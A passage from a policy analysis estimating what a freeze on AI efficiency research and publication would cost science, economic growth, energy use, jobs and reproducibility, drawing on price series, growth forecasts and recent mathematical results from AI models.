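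These failures make the high case for medicine less likely, since it depends on agents doing much of the work of biologists and trial managers. If agents from mid-2026 can't run a machine-learning project, where experiments are quick and cheap, they are unlikely to be able to run a drug programme. A freeze now would preserve capable assistants but probably stop progress before agents could work as independent scientists.

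Models may already be choosing mathematical problems as well as solving them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the October questions were too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on that point.

### Efficiency research or larger training runs

The general estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how much of this record came from efficiency research. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of *a*, efficiency research supplies this share of the growth on a logarithmic scale:

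share = ln a / (ln a + ln 5)

Ho and colleagues' two estimates of *a*, 3 and 6, put the share between 41% and 53%. The analysis by Mertens and colleagues implies only 10 to 20% at the frontier. All these estimates rely on data from before the 2026 results, and none is specific to mathematics. One third is a reasonable working figure for the share, but it is a judgement.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the jump from Astra to its successor came from a better training method and how much from more computation. OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, and the model had solved Navier–Stokes by 5 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it went on to settle more than 100 open problems in under a month of training.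 A week is very short for training a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI probably continued from an earlier one.

Some of the results also depended on using more compute at inference. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they wrote roughly 130 billion fragments of text, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. A freeze on efficiency research would not stop a laboratory from using that much compute on an existing model, but it might stop improvements to the software that lets agents divide up work, since the website draft covers efficiency in "use".

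The draft treaties would cap training compute at about a hundredth of what the largest training runs use now. Under that cap, but without a freeze on efficiency research, developers could legally match today's best models once algorithms had become 100 times more efficient. That would take about four years at a threefold gain per year, two and a half years at a sixfold gain, and less than two years at the 16-fold median in MIRI's study of catch-up progress.

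For those first years, the cap alone would keep new models from surpassing existing ones, so the freeze would add little to the loss at the frontier. After that, the freeze would cause most of the loss to science. The estimate depends on researchers being able to keep finding better algorithms with small training runs, and past advances give some reason to doubt that they could.

### How the start date changes the loss

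The record in mathematics shows how much the cost of a freeze depends on when it begins.

| Freeze begins | Strongest model kept | Record in research mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | None of the results described here |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 68 Erdős problems, across all attempts |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's unreleased model | 372 families of claimed results, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main ones |

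A freeze in 2023, combined with a cap, would have left scientists with GPT-4-level models, which could help write code and summarise papers. Every mathematical result in this section came later. Without a cap, developers could still have trained larger models, but by September 2026 they would have needed 50 to 500 times as much computation to match a given frontier model, assuming algorithms would have become three to six times as efficient each year without the freeze.

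A freeze that began today would leave all of these results in place, but it would forgo what later models would have added, which could be substantial. Astra and its successor appeared within weeks of each other. A freeze between their releases would have kept Astra, which solved five of Bloom's problems, but lost the successor, which helped raise the total to 17. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Epoch AI held Astra to stricter conditions and some of the 17 solutions came from elsewhere.

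For now, the benefit of waiting also depends on who can use the newest model. Unless OpenAI releases it, other scientists would have to work with Astra and its rivals during a freeze.

### How long existing models would remain useful

Running the same model repeatedly brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and concluded that 100 more attempts would not solve many more problems. Even together, all the models it had tested would probably solve less than 70% of the problems, however many times they were run, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Astra's 172 failed attempts at Bloom's remaining problems fit this pattern. Within two or three years, today's models would probably have found all the mathematical results they can reach alone.

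Scientists working with the models could keep making progress for longer. Buckmaster and Alpöge are experts who started early, and their work still took almost a year. Most scientists have had little time to learn what models like Astra can do. A specialist who knows which questions to ask and which results to distrust can make up for some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found. Good software for a particular laboratory or type of data also takes years to build. AlphaFold 2's effect on basic research was still growing three years after its release, and a general-purpose model has many more possible uses.

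Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former head of India's central bank, argues in Mint that only a few businesses can make full use of the most advanced models.

A reasonable guess is that science would keep making substantial new gains from existing models for five to ten years after a freeze, though no study measures this directly. The gains would last about five years if the models mostly sped up coding and literature searches, which researchers can adopt quickly. They would last closer to ten if laboratories reorganised their work around agents and governments allowed enough new data centres to run them. After a freeze in 2023, three to five years would have been more likely, with smaller gains each year, because GPT-4 could do fewer research tasks.

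If that guess is right, a 20-year freeze starting now would set science back relatively little in its first few years and much more in its second decade, by which time most laboratories would have got what they could from the old models. A five-year freeze might end before many scientists noticed the loss.

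## The price of AI and its effect on economic output

Most people who pay for general-purpose models work for firms and aren't scientists. How those firms use AI depends on its price as well as its abilities, and efficiency research affects both.

### What sets the price of a task

AI companies charge by the token, one of the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. The cost of a finished task is the product of four quantities:

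price of a task = tokens used × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup

Efficiency research mainly lowers the number of tokens per answer and the amount of arithmetic per token. A better-trained model may reach an answer in fewer steps and so write fewer tokens. A mixture-of-experts model splits its network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. Better chips and software that uses them more fully lower the cost per FLOP, and competition lowers the markup.

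In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models can't charge much more than the cost of the computing, so their prices are a better guide to technical progress. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, they were left with a gain of roughly 3-fold a year from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency research accounts for between half and two thirds of the total fall in price, and hardware for 11 to 16%. Most of the rest is probably competition.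 The split is uncertain, since Tadepalli gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the algorithmic part on the science test.

Both draft treaties would also ban faster AI chips, so a freeze in that form would stop two of the three causes of falling prices. Competition could still lower prices, but only by reducing existing markups, so a company that charges twice its costs could halve its price only once. Firms could also keep adopting published techniques they haven't used yet. After a few years, though, the price of a given capability would probably level off.

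### Why the price series disagree

Published estimates of the yearly fall in the price of AI range from less than 2-fold to 50-fold. The highest estimate comes from an older Epoch AI dataset, which tracks the cheapest model that matches a given test score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens.

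*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a newer Epoch AI analysis, counts the full cost of answering a question instead of the price per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks token prices for different classes of model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index, like those statisticians use for computers, to estimate how the posted price of a given level of capability changes across all the models on sale.

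| Series | What it tracks | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token for a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (median), range 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Price per token by class of model | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier) |
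| Zhu | Posted price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task at a given capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | No clear trend |

Much of the disagreement about how fast prices fall comes from how new the measured capability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A study that concentrates on recent achievements will therefore report a much faster fall than one that covers the whole market. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, in which case the early part of the fall would come from competition rather than research. Pplware's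 *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that they didn't test this explanation.

Both Epoch AI series are based on a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Most customers save less, because switching takes work and they don't always do it.

The older Epoch AI series also leaves out reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per question because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this omission as one reason for their lower estimate, along with their later starting date. The date is a weaker explanation, because the median price drop in Epoch AI's data increases from 50-fold to 200-fold when the analysis uses only prices from January 2024 onwards.

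All of these rates are unstable over short periods. Half of the fall in Zhu's per-token index came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The result also depends on which tests make up the capability scale. Zhu suspects that developers trained models on material from six of these tests, and leaving those six out lowers the yearly fall from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold.

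The first version of Zhu's paper included a result for the price per completed task, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 revision. Depending on the time window and method, the estimated price rose by 36% a year, more than doubled, or fell by 38%, and every estimate is compatible with no change. The main problem is that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in summer 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's analysis. The per-task index is therefore too weak to be evidence against the large falls that Roodman and Bye report.

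The part of the price decline that comes from better algorithms matters more for estimating the cost of a freeze than the total decline does. The best available estimate for that part is a factor of about 3 a year, which is close to the estimates for training.

Zhu's data also give some idea of what would happen to prices without new models. The whole fall in the per-token index came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Models that stayed on sale became only 7% cheaper each year, a rate that would cut their prices by about half over ten years. If the price of a given capability instead kept falling by 40% a year, the rate for the whole market, it would drop to less than a hundredth of its starting level in the same period.

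That comparison probably makes a freeze look too harmful. Sellers have little reason to cut the price of an old model when customers are about to move to a new one, but they might compete harder on price if no new models were coming. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in summer 2026.

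### What a lower price is worth

The newest AI abilities are becoming more expensive to use even as older ones become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are bigger and reason for longer. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI explains that harder tasks often need more steps, and that this cost recurs with every use, unlike the cost of training. It also argues that the cost of any given capability then falls quickly. A freeze on efficiency research would interrupt that decline and leave the latest abilities close to their initial price.

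Still, that price may already be low enough for many uses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person for tasks that the models complete half the time. If a person would charge $100 for a task and a model costs $3, making the model free would save the customer only another $3.

A firm also has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the result. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post argued that these costs will fall much more slowly than the cost of the model. Efficiency research would reduce the cost of failed attempts more than the cost of checking.

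A freeze on AI prices would cost little for work that AI can already do in place of an expensive professional. It would cost more for uses worth only a few cents each but repeated in enormous numbers, such as checking every line of a company's accounts. The largest loss would come from tasks that no current model can do. Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ mainly over how many such tasks there are and how soon AI will do them.

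### Forecasts from less than 1% to rapid growth

The best-known cautious forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work:

gain over ten years = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%

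About 20% of work, measured by wages, is exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumed that automating 23% of that exposed work would be profitable within ten years, and that AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by 14.4%. On these assumptions, AI adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The result depends most on the 23%, which comes from a study of whether computer vision was worth its cost at the prices of the time. The calculation leaves out new products and faster scientific progress.

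Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), but interpreted the evidence on exposure, profitability and savings differently. They estimated 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% higher by 2035 and almost 3% higher by 2055. The group expects AI's boost to annual growth to peak in the early 2030s and then nearly disappear, because it assumes that firms will eventually finish adopting AI for the tasks that suit it.

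In GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms determines what fraction of all tasks AI can do. The remaining computation runs AI workers. Their output pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks and add more AI workers. Because the number of chips can grow much faster than the number of people, yearly economic growth in the model reaches double digits.

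GATE's result depends on the assumption that enough computation can eventually automate every task. If some essential tasks could not be automated, they would limit growth in the rest of the economy, just as clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development. Acemoglu's calculation has the opposite weakness, because it uses the abilities and prices of early chatbots as a guide to the next ten years.

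### Adoption, profits and productivity

Experiments on single tasks often find large gains. In one, programmers with GitHub's AI assistant finished a coding exercise 56% faster. In a bigger set of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks.

These gains have been hard to find in wages or working hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no clear effect on earnings or hours. The data end in 2024, before capable agents were available.

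The economist Raghuram Rajan writes in Mint that some early adopters already use AI to negotiate contracts and reconcile invoices with deliveries. But he thinks mainstream adoption is slow, and his bank still can't offer a chatbot that resolves a problem with a transfer. Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers in non-technology companies to speed up adoption.

A September 2026 analysis in MyJoyOnline reports that the AI industry spends far more than it earns and that some firms that adopted AI are disappointed with it. It also reports that AI boosted the British economy that summer. A former government adviser said that Britain, whose growth strategy relies heavily on AI, has "no plan B".

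So far, this evidence fits the cautious forecasts better than it fits GATE. It is weak evidence about the long run, because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Slow adoption lowers the economic cost of a freeze in its early years, since most firms would still have a lot to gain from existing models.

AI companies may be selling below cost because investors expect better models later, as another reader suggested under Roodman and Bye's post. If so, some of the fall in prices is a subsidy, and a freeze could end it and push prices up. However, the companies would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs, so they might make a profit at current prices. A freeze would also be a shock to investment. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry quoted in MyJoyOnline, said a slowdown "could burst the bubble". That loss would come mostly at the start of the freeze, and some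 of the money would move to other industries.

### Losing 0.1 or 0.5 points of growth a year

Small differences in growth add up over several decades. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without a freeze, and that the freeze lowers this by *x*, written as a decimal. After 30 years, output is below what it would have been by

shortfall = 1 − ((1.02 − *x*) / 1.02)<sup>30</sup>

| | 0.1 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
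|---|---|---|
| Output in year 30 (today = 100, no freeze = 181) | 176 | 156 |
| Shortfall in year 30 | 3% | 14% |
| Shortfall if the loss begins only in year 11 | 2% | 9% |
| Total lost over 30 years | 0.7 years of today's output | 3.3 years of today's output |

The economy reaches its year-30 output about a year and a half later than it would have without the freeze in the first case, and more than seven years later in the second. The row for a later start is more realistic if existing models keep yielding new gains for the first decade.

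The examples assume a constant loss for 30 years, which won't fit every technology. The light bulb raised output as it spread, but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. The electric motor added to growth for much longer, because better motors kept leading to new machines and new ways of organising factories. A freeze would make AI more like the light bulb. Firms would still adopt it, but improvements in the technology would no longer lead to new rounds of adoption.

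A freeze would prevent very little of the gain Acemoglu forecasts, because the models he had in mind already exist. Falling prices could still make more tasks worth automating. If they doubled the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate from 23% to 46%, the gain would rise by another 0.66% over ten years, or nearly 0.07 points a year. A freeze could cause a loss of roughly that size each year until AI had reached all the exposed tasks. In the Penn Wharton forecast, AI as a whole adds only about 0.1 points a year on average until 2055, and much of that would happen even with a freeze. Based on these cautious forecasts, a loss of 0.1 points a year for 30 years is a high estimate.

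The 0.5-point case would require a freeze to block about three quarters of Aghion and Bunel's median gain of 0.68 points, which seems too much. If existing models could deliver half of that gain, and the freeze blocked two thirds of the other half while the compute cap blocked the remaining third, the freeze would cut growth by about 0.2 points a year. Output would then be around 6% lower after 30 years. Neither fraction comes from data, but the result is a reasonable central estimate.

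Under GATE's assumptions, even 0.5 points would be far too low. Almost all of the growth in GATE comes from automating work that no current model can do. As in mathematics, the compute cap would block most of that automation at first, and the freeze would matter more later. The loss could exceed today's entire output. But an economy in which AI can do every task contains the systems a freeze is meant to prevent, so that growth would come with whatever risk those systems bring.

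### Electricity and the rebound effect

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 for AI and ordinary computing, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected their use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

Better methods save a great deal of electricity per use. Google reported in 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, though this includes gains from better hardware and fuller use of its machines. In an experiment cited by Gundlach and colleagues, energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 on the same hardware.

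Total use doesn't fall by anything like as much, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If efficient methods cut both the energy and the price of each task by a factor *f*, then

total energy after ÷ total energy before = *f*<sup>(ε − 1)</sup>

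If AI becomes three times as energy-efficient, the change in total energy use depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, people run 1.7 times as many tasks and total energy use falls by 42%. With an elasticity of 1, the extra use exactly cancels the saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, people run more than five times as many tasks and energy use rises by 73%.

Using data on purchases of language models, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that short-run price elasticities of demand are just above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut increases use by slightly more than 1%. If these estimates are right, efficiency research has little immediate effect on total electricity use. The response could be larger over several years, once firms have built new products around cheap AI. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024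 than in 2023, even though individual requests became far more efficient. Much of that growth would have happened without AI.

If chips are scarce and every available one is already running, a more efficient method lets them do more work but barely changes how much power they draw. Electricity use then depends on how many chips companies install. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI report allows, would probably save more electricity than the research ban.

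The main loss from a freeze would be less useful work from each unit of electricity, not higher total electricity use. This matters most where power is scarce. For example, a hospital on an unreliable grid might be unable to run a diagnostic model but able to run a version that needs a tenth of the electricity.

### Jobs and the case for more time

A freeze might spare some workers sudden job loss. Rajan argues that slower construction of data centres would raise the cost of using AI, making it less attractive to replace employees. Firms would have more time to redesign jobs so that AI helps workers, and governments would have more time to prepare. He does not estimate how many jobs this would save, and he wants to slow AI development, not stop it.

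There is some evidence that the danger is real. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same jobs had done much better. The study controlled for shocks that affected whole firms, but interest rates rose and a technology hiring boom ended at about the same time, so AI's share of the decline is hard to establish.

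The Danish records point the other way. So does a 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations in America was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of new technology. The Yale study covers the whole workforce, so its finding is compatible with serious harm to a small group of young workers. The Danish study is harder to dismiss because it looked at 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots.

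The benefit can be compared with the loss of output. Suppose a freeze prevented 5% of workers from losing jobs and having to take new ones at 20% lower pay, and that wages make up 60% of output. The avoided loss of earnings would be

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.6% of output a year

That is much less than the 3% shortfall in year 30 of the smaller growth example, though it would arrive sooner and go to people who could least afford the loss. The estimate also leaves out the distress and poor health that often follow a layoff. If AI threatened half of all jobs within a few years, the same formula would give 6% of output, and the case for delay would be far stronger.

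A freeze could do only so much for these workers, because existing models would stay on sale. The fall in young people's employment began with those models, and Redwood Research's estimate suggests that current AI is already cheap enough to replace people at the tasks it can do. A freeze would mainly protect workers whose jobs today's models can't do.

Other policies could slow the replacement of workers without stopping research. Rajan mentions tax credits for training employees and taxes on companies' use of tokens. A government could raise or lower a token tax as evidence about jobs came in, and exempt hospitals and laboratories from it. Neither draft treaty lets a government adjust a research ban in this way.

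## Preprints, shared code and reproducibility

Most people who use an efficient AI method learned it from a paper or copied it from code shared freely online, so a freeze has to stop publication as well as research. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms and gives the transformer as an example, since a single paper set off the development of large language models. But researchers also depend on open papers and code to find each other's mistakes.

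### How machine learning came to publish in the open

A preprint is a scientific paper that its authors make public before other experts review it. Most machine learning preprints appear on arXiv, a free online archive. arXiv grew out of an email list that the string theorist Joanne Cohn started in 1989 to send unpublished papers to colleagues. Paul Ginsparg, another physicist, automated the process in 1991, according to Physics Today (2026).

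Machine learning researchers adopted preprints because their field moves faster than peer review. Journals can take months to review a paper, and each of the main conferences meets only once a year. A preprint lets authors claim an idea immediately and others build on it. When the ICLR conference began in 2013, it asked authors to post their submissions on arXiv and had reviewers discuss them in public. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, appeared on arXiv in June 2017, six months before it was presented at the NeurIPS conference.

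Researchers submitted about 3,000 papers a month to arXiv in 2001 and over 30,000 in March 2026, though these figures include physics, mathematics and other subjects. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions in 2026, 24% more than the year before.

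Authors often share their code on GitHub and their trained models on Hugging Face, where anyone can download a model's weights (the parameter values set by training). Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Between January and August 2026, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Many of these are variations on a few originals. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen alone, so the totals better indicate how much people reuse models than how many new ones they create.

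GitHub hosted over 5 million AI projects in late 2025, up from 1 million in 2020. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, a public project isn't necessarily open in a meaningful sense. A developer may release a model's weights but not the data or code that produced them.

### What a publication ban would change for a university group

Suppose a professor, four doctoral students and a partner laboratory abroad discover an optimiser that trains language models with a third less computation. Today, they could post the paper and code within a week. Under either draft treaty, they would first have to find out whether the rules restricted the method. If the regulator had prohibited such work, the group would have to stop its experiments, and the publication clause would affect most uses of its existing results.

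Preprints are hard to take back. arXiv keeps earlier versions online even when authors withdraw a paper, and readers may have copied it within hours. A regulator would therefore want to check borderline papers before anyone posted them. The NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML conferences together receive roughly 63,000 submissions a year. If one in ten raised a legal question and each ruling took an examiner two working days, the regulator would need about 57 full-time examiners. That is affordable, and the regulator could recruit them from the many qualified people the ban would put out of work.

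Delay would be a bigger problem than staffing. The NeurIPS chairs explain that letting authors answer every late objection would have added weeks to the reviewing timeline and derailed conference planning. A legal ruling would be hard to fit into that schedule, so authors would probably need clearance before they submitted.

Peer review also spreads unpublished results, because a conference sends each manuscript to several reviewers, often in different countries, before deciding whether to accept it. Uploading a prohibited result for review could therefore count as sharing it, even if the conference later rejected the paper. Organisers couldn't safely rely on volunteer reviewers to keep such a result confidential. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke rules on using language models that they had explicitly agreed to, according to *On Violations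 of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026).

The professor might still be able to lecture on older methods. But doctoral students learn research by attempting something new under supervision, and the clause forbids supervising prohibited work. Many universities also require students to make their theses public. A student three years into a project on optimisers would have to start again on another topic.

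The rules on hosting code would matter even when nobody wrote a paper. Programmers often improve efficiency by changing a few lines in a shared library such as PyTorch, which chatbot developers and hospital researchers both use. A site with millions of repositories can't have experts read every change, so it would have to use automatic filters or ask users to declare restricted work. Filters would miss some prohibited code and block some legal code.

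Restrictions could make collaboration difficult even for colleagues in the same building. American export law treats showing a controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, and Scher and colleagues suggest this rule as one way to contain restricted research. If governments adopted it, foreign students might need a licence to attend their research group's meetings.

### Why authors would withhold permitted work

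An author near an unclear boundary has to weigh the value of a paper, *B*, against the probability *p* that a regulator will later call it restricted and the loss *L* if that happens. Publishing makes sense only if

B > p × L

If prosecution would harm an author 200 times as much as publishing a paper would help them, even a 1% risk of prosecution is too high. The author bears this risk alone, while other scientists receive much of the benefit of publication, and nobody would punish the author for withholding a legal paper.

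Other people can also stop a paper. Suppose a co-author, a university lawyer, a conference and a code platform must all approve it, and each independently approves 90% of borderline papers that are legal. Only 66% of these papers would get all four approvals. The real loss might be smaller, since the four would often object to the same papers.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* guesses that a publication ban would deter about 99.9% of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so at that rate only about 70 of them would be willing to break the law. No data supports the guess, but a ban that frightened that many people would also deter legal work.

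NeurIPS showed this kind of caution in March 2026, when its organisers stated in that year's conference handbook that they couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under American sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The policy as published affected dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers were unsure how far it restricted publishing, editing and reviewing, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

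Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that the organisers reversed the policy within days, after China's largest federation for technology professionals announced a boycott. The organisers apologised, saying that they had issued the policy in error and had meant to exclude only organisations on a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. So even an experienced conference with access to legal advice can bar work that it is free to publish. The conference corrected this mistake quickly because thousands of people could see it, but few would notice if individual authors quietly abandoned their papers.

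### Reproducibility and data leakage

Openness matters to science partly because it lets other people check results. A result is computationally reproducible if running the original code on the original data produces it again. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) uses a broader standard, which also requires the analysis to be correct. A paper can meet the first standard and fail the second, because flawed code may give the same wrong answer every time.

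Kapoor and Narayanan studied a flaw called data leakage. Researchers normally test a model on data they kept out of its training. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model anyway. For example, if a hospital uses two scans of a patient for training and a third for testing, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. It will then score well on the test but do worse on new patients.

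Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 329 papers. The 2023 journal version lowered the number of papers to 294. Both counts cover only papers that someone had checked, so neither is an error rate. Many more papers probably contain unnoticed leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predict civil wars. Some had claimed that complex machine-learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. In one case, the original researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. Outsiders can rarely find an error like that without the code and the data.

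A harder test of reproducibility is to rebuild a method from its description alone. Edward Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried this with 255 papers and succeeded with about 64% of them. He did much better when the authors answered his questions. During a freeze, researchers working near the limit of what is allowed might be reluctant to answer, since explaining a method could count as helping someone with prohibited research.

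### Cheap methods as a check on expensive results

For the largest models, the main obstacle to replication is the amount of computing required. Under the MIRI report's proposal, a university could keep computing power equivalent to at most 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3 on those chips would take nearly six years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the university could train a model of similar ability in about 11 weeks.

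Training a comparable model would not be an exact replication. The university could test whether claims about DeepSeek-V3 also hold for another model of the same ability, but not whether DeepSeek's own training code works as described. Both drafts would ban an exact rerun as too large. Under the compute cap, outsiders could train a comparable model to check such results only if methods became more efficient, and the freeze would prevent that.

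Efficiency methods also help researchers study a model without retraining it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 35 at 4 bits, so it can fit on one H100 instead of two. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models ready for further training, is the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the report that Constellation Research quotes. Rounding the parameters can change a model's answers, so a failed replication on a compressed version doesn't prove that the original result was wrong.

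Researchers could keep using today's compression tools during a freeze. They would not get better ones, but they would also need them less, because the compute cap would stop developers from training larger models.

Outsiders can learn much more if developers release more than the weights. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, also publishes its training data, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and ablations (experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect). With a checkpoint, a researcher can rerun the last part of training instead of all of it. But ablations can reveal which methods save computation, so a strict regulator might restrict them even though they are among the most useful parts of the release.

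### Laboratories already disclose less

Outsiders lose nothing from a publication ban if a company would have kept the result secret anyway, and leading laboratories have become more secretive. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others.

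*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were particularly secretive about training data and training compute, which outsiders need to know to measure efficiency.

The true decline may be smaller, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The added companies can't explain those two falls, although the new criteria might explain part of them. The index covers only companies, so it doesn't measure whether universities are publishing less.

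If the leading laboratories keep disclosing less, the loss from a publication ban would fall mainly on universities, nonprofits such as Ai2 and companies that still release their models. Their work would also become more valuable to other scientists. Even so, growing secrecy probably reduces the total loss from a ban, because the largest companies would already be withholding results from experiments that universities can't afford.

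A freeze could also give researchers more time to check old results. A team that spends a year replicating a training method today may find that everyone now uses a different one. If standard methods changed slowly, the replication would remain useful for much longer. Conferences already make some room for such work, and the NeurIPS 2026 website lists a separate call for reproducibility.

Researchers also do few replications because universities and funders mostly reward new findings, and a freeze wouldn't change that unless governments paid for replication. Careful replication can also involve varying a method's settings. If one setting saved a lot of computation, the team would have made a restricted discovery by accident. Researchers in medicine or political science who check how their colleagues used existing models would face little of that risk. Those fields would probably gain the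 most from a slower pace, and Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in both.

### What could recover after a freeze

If a freeze ended after 20 years, researchers could start posting papers again almost immediately. arXiv would probably still exist, since physicists and mathematicians use it too, and the older literature would still be there. Authors could release any withheld manuscripts they had kept. Code platforms could remove their filters within weeks.

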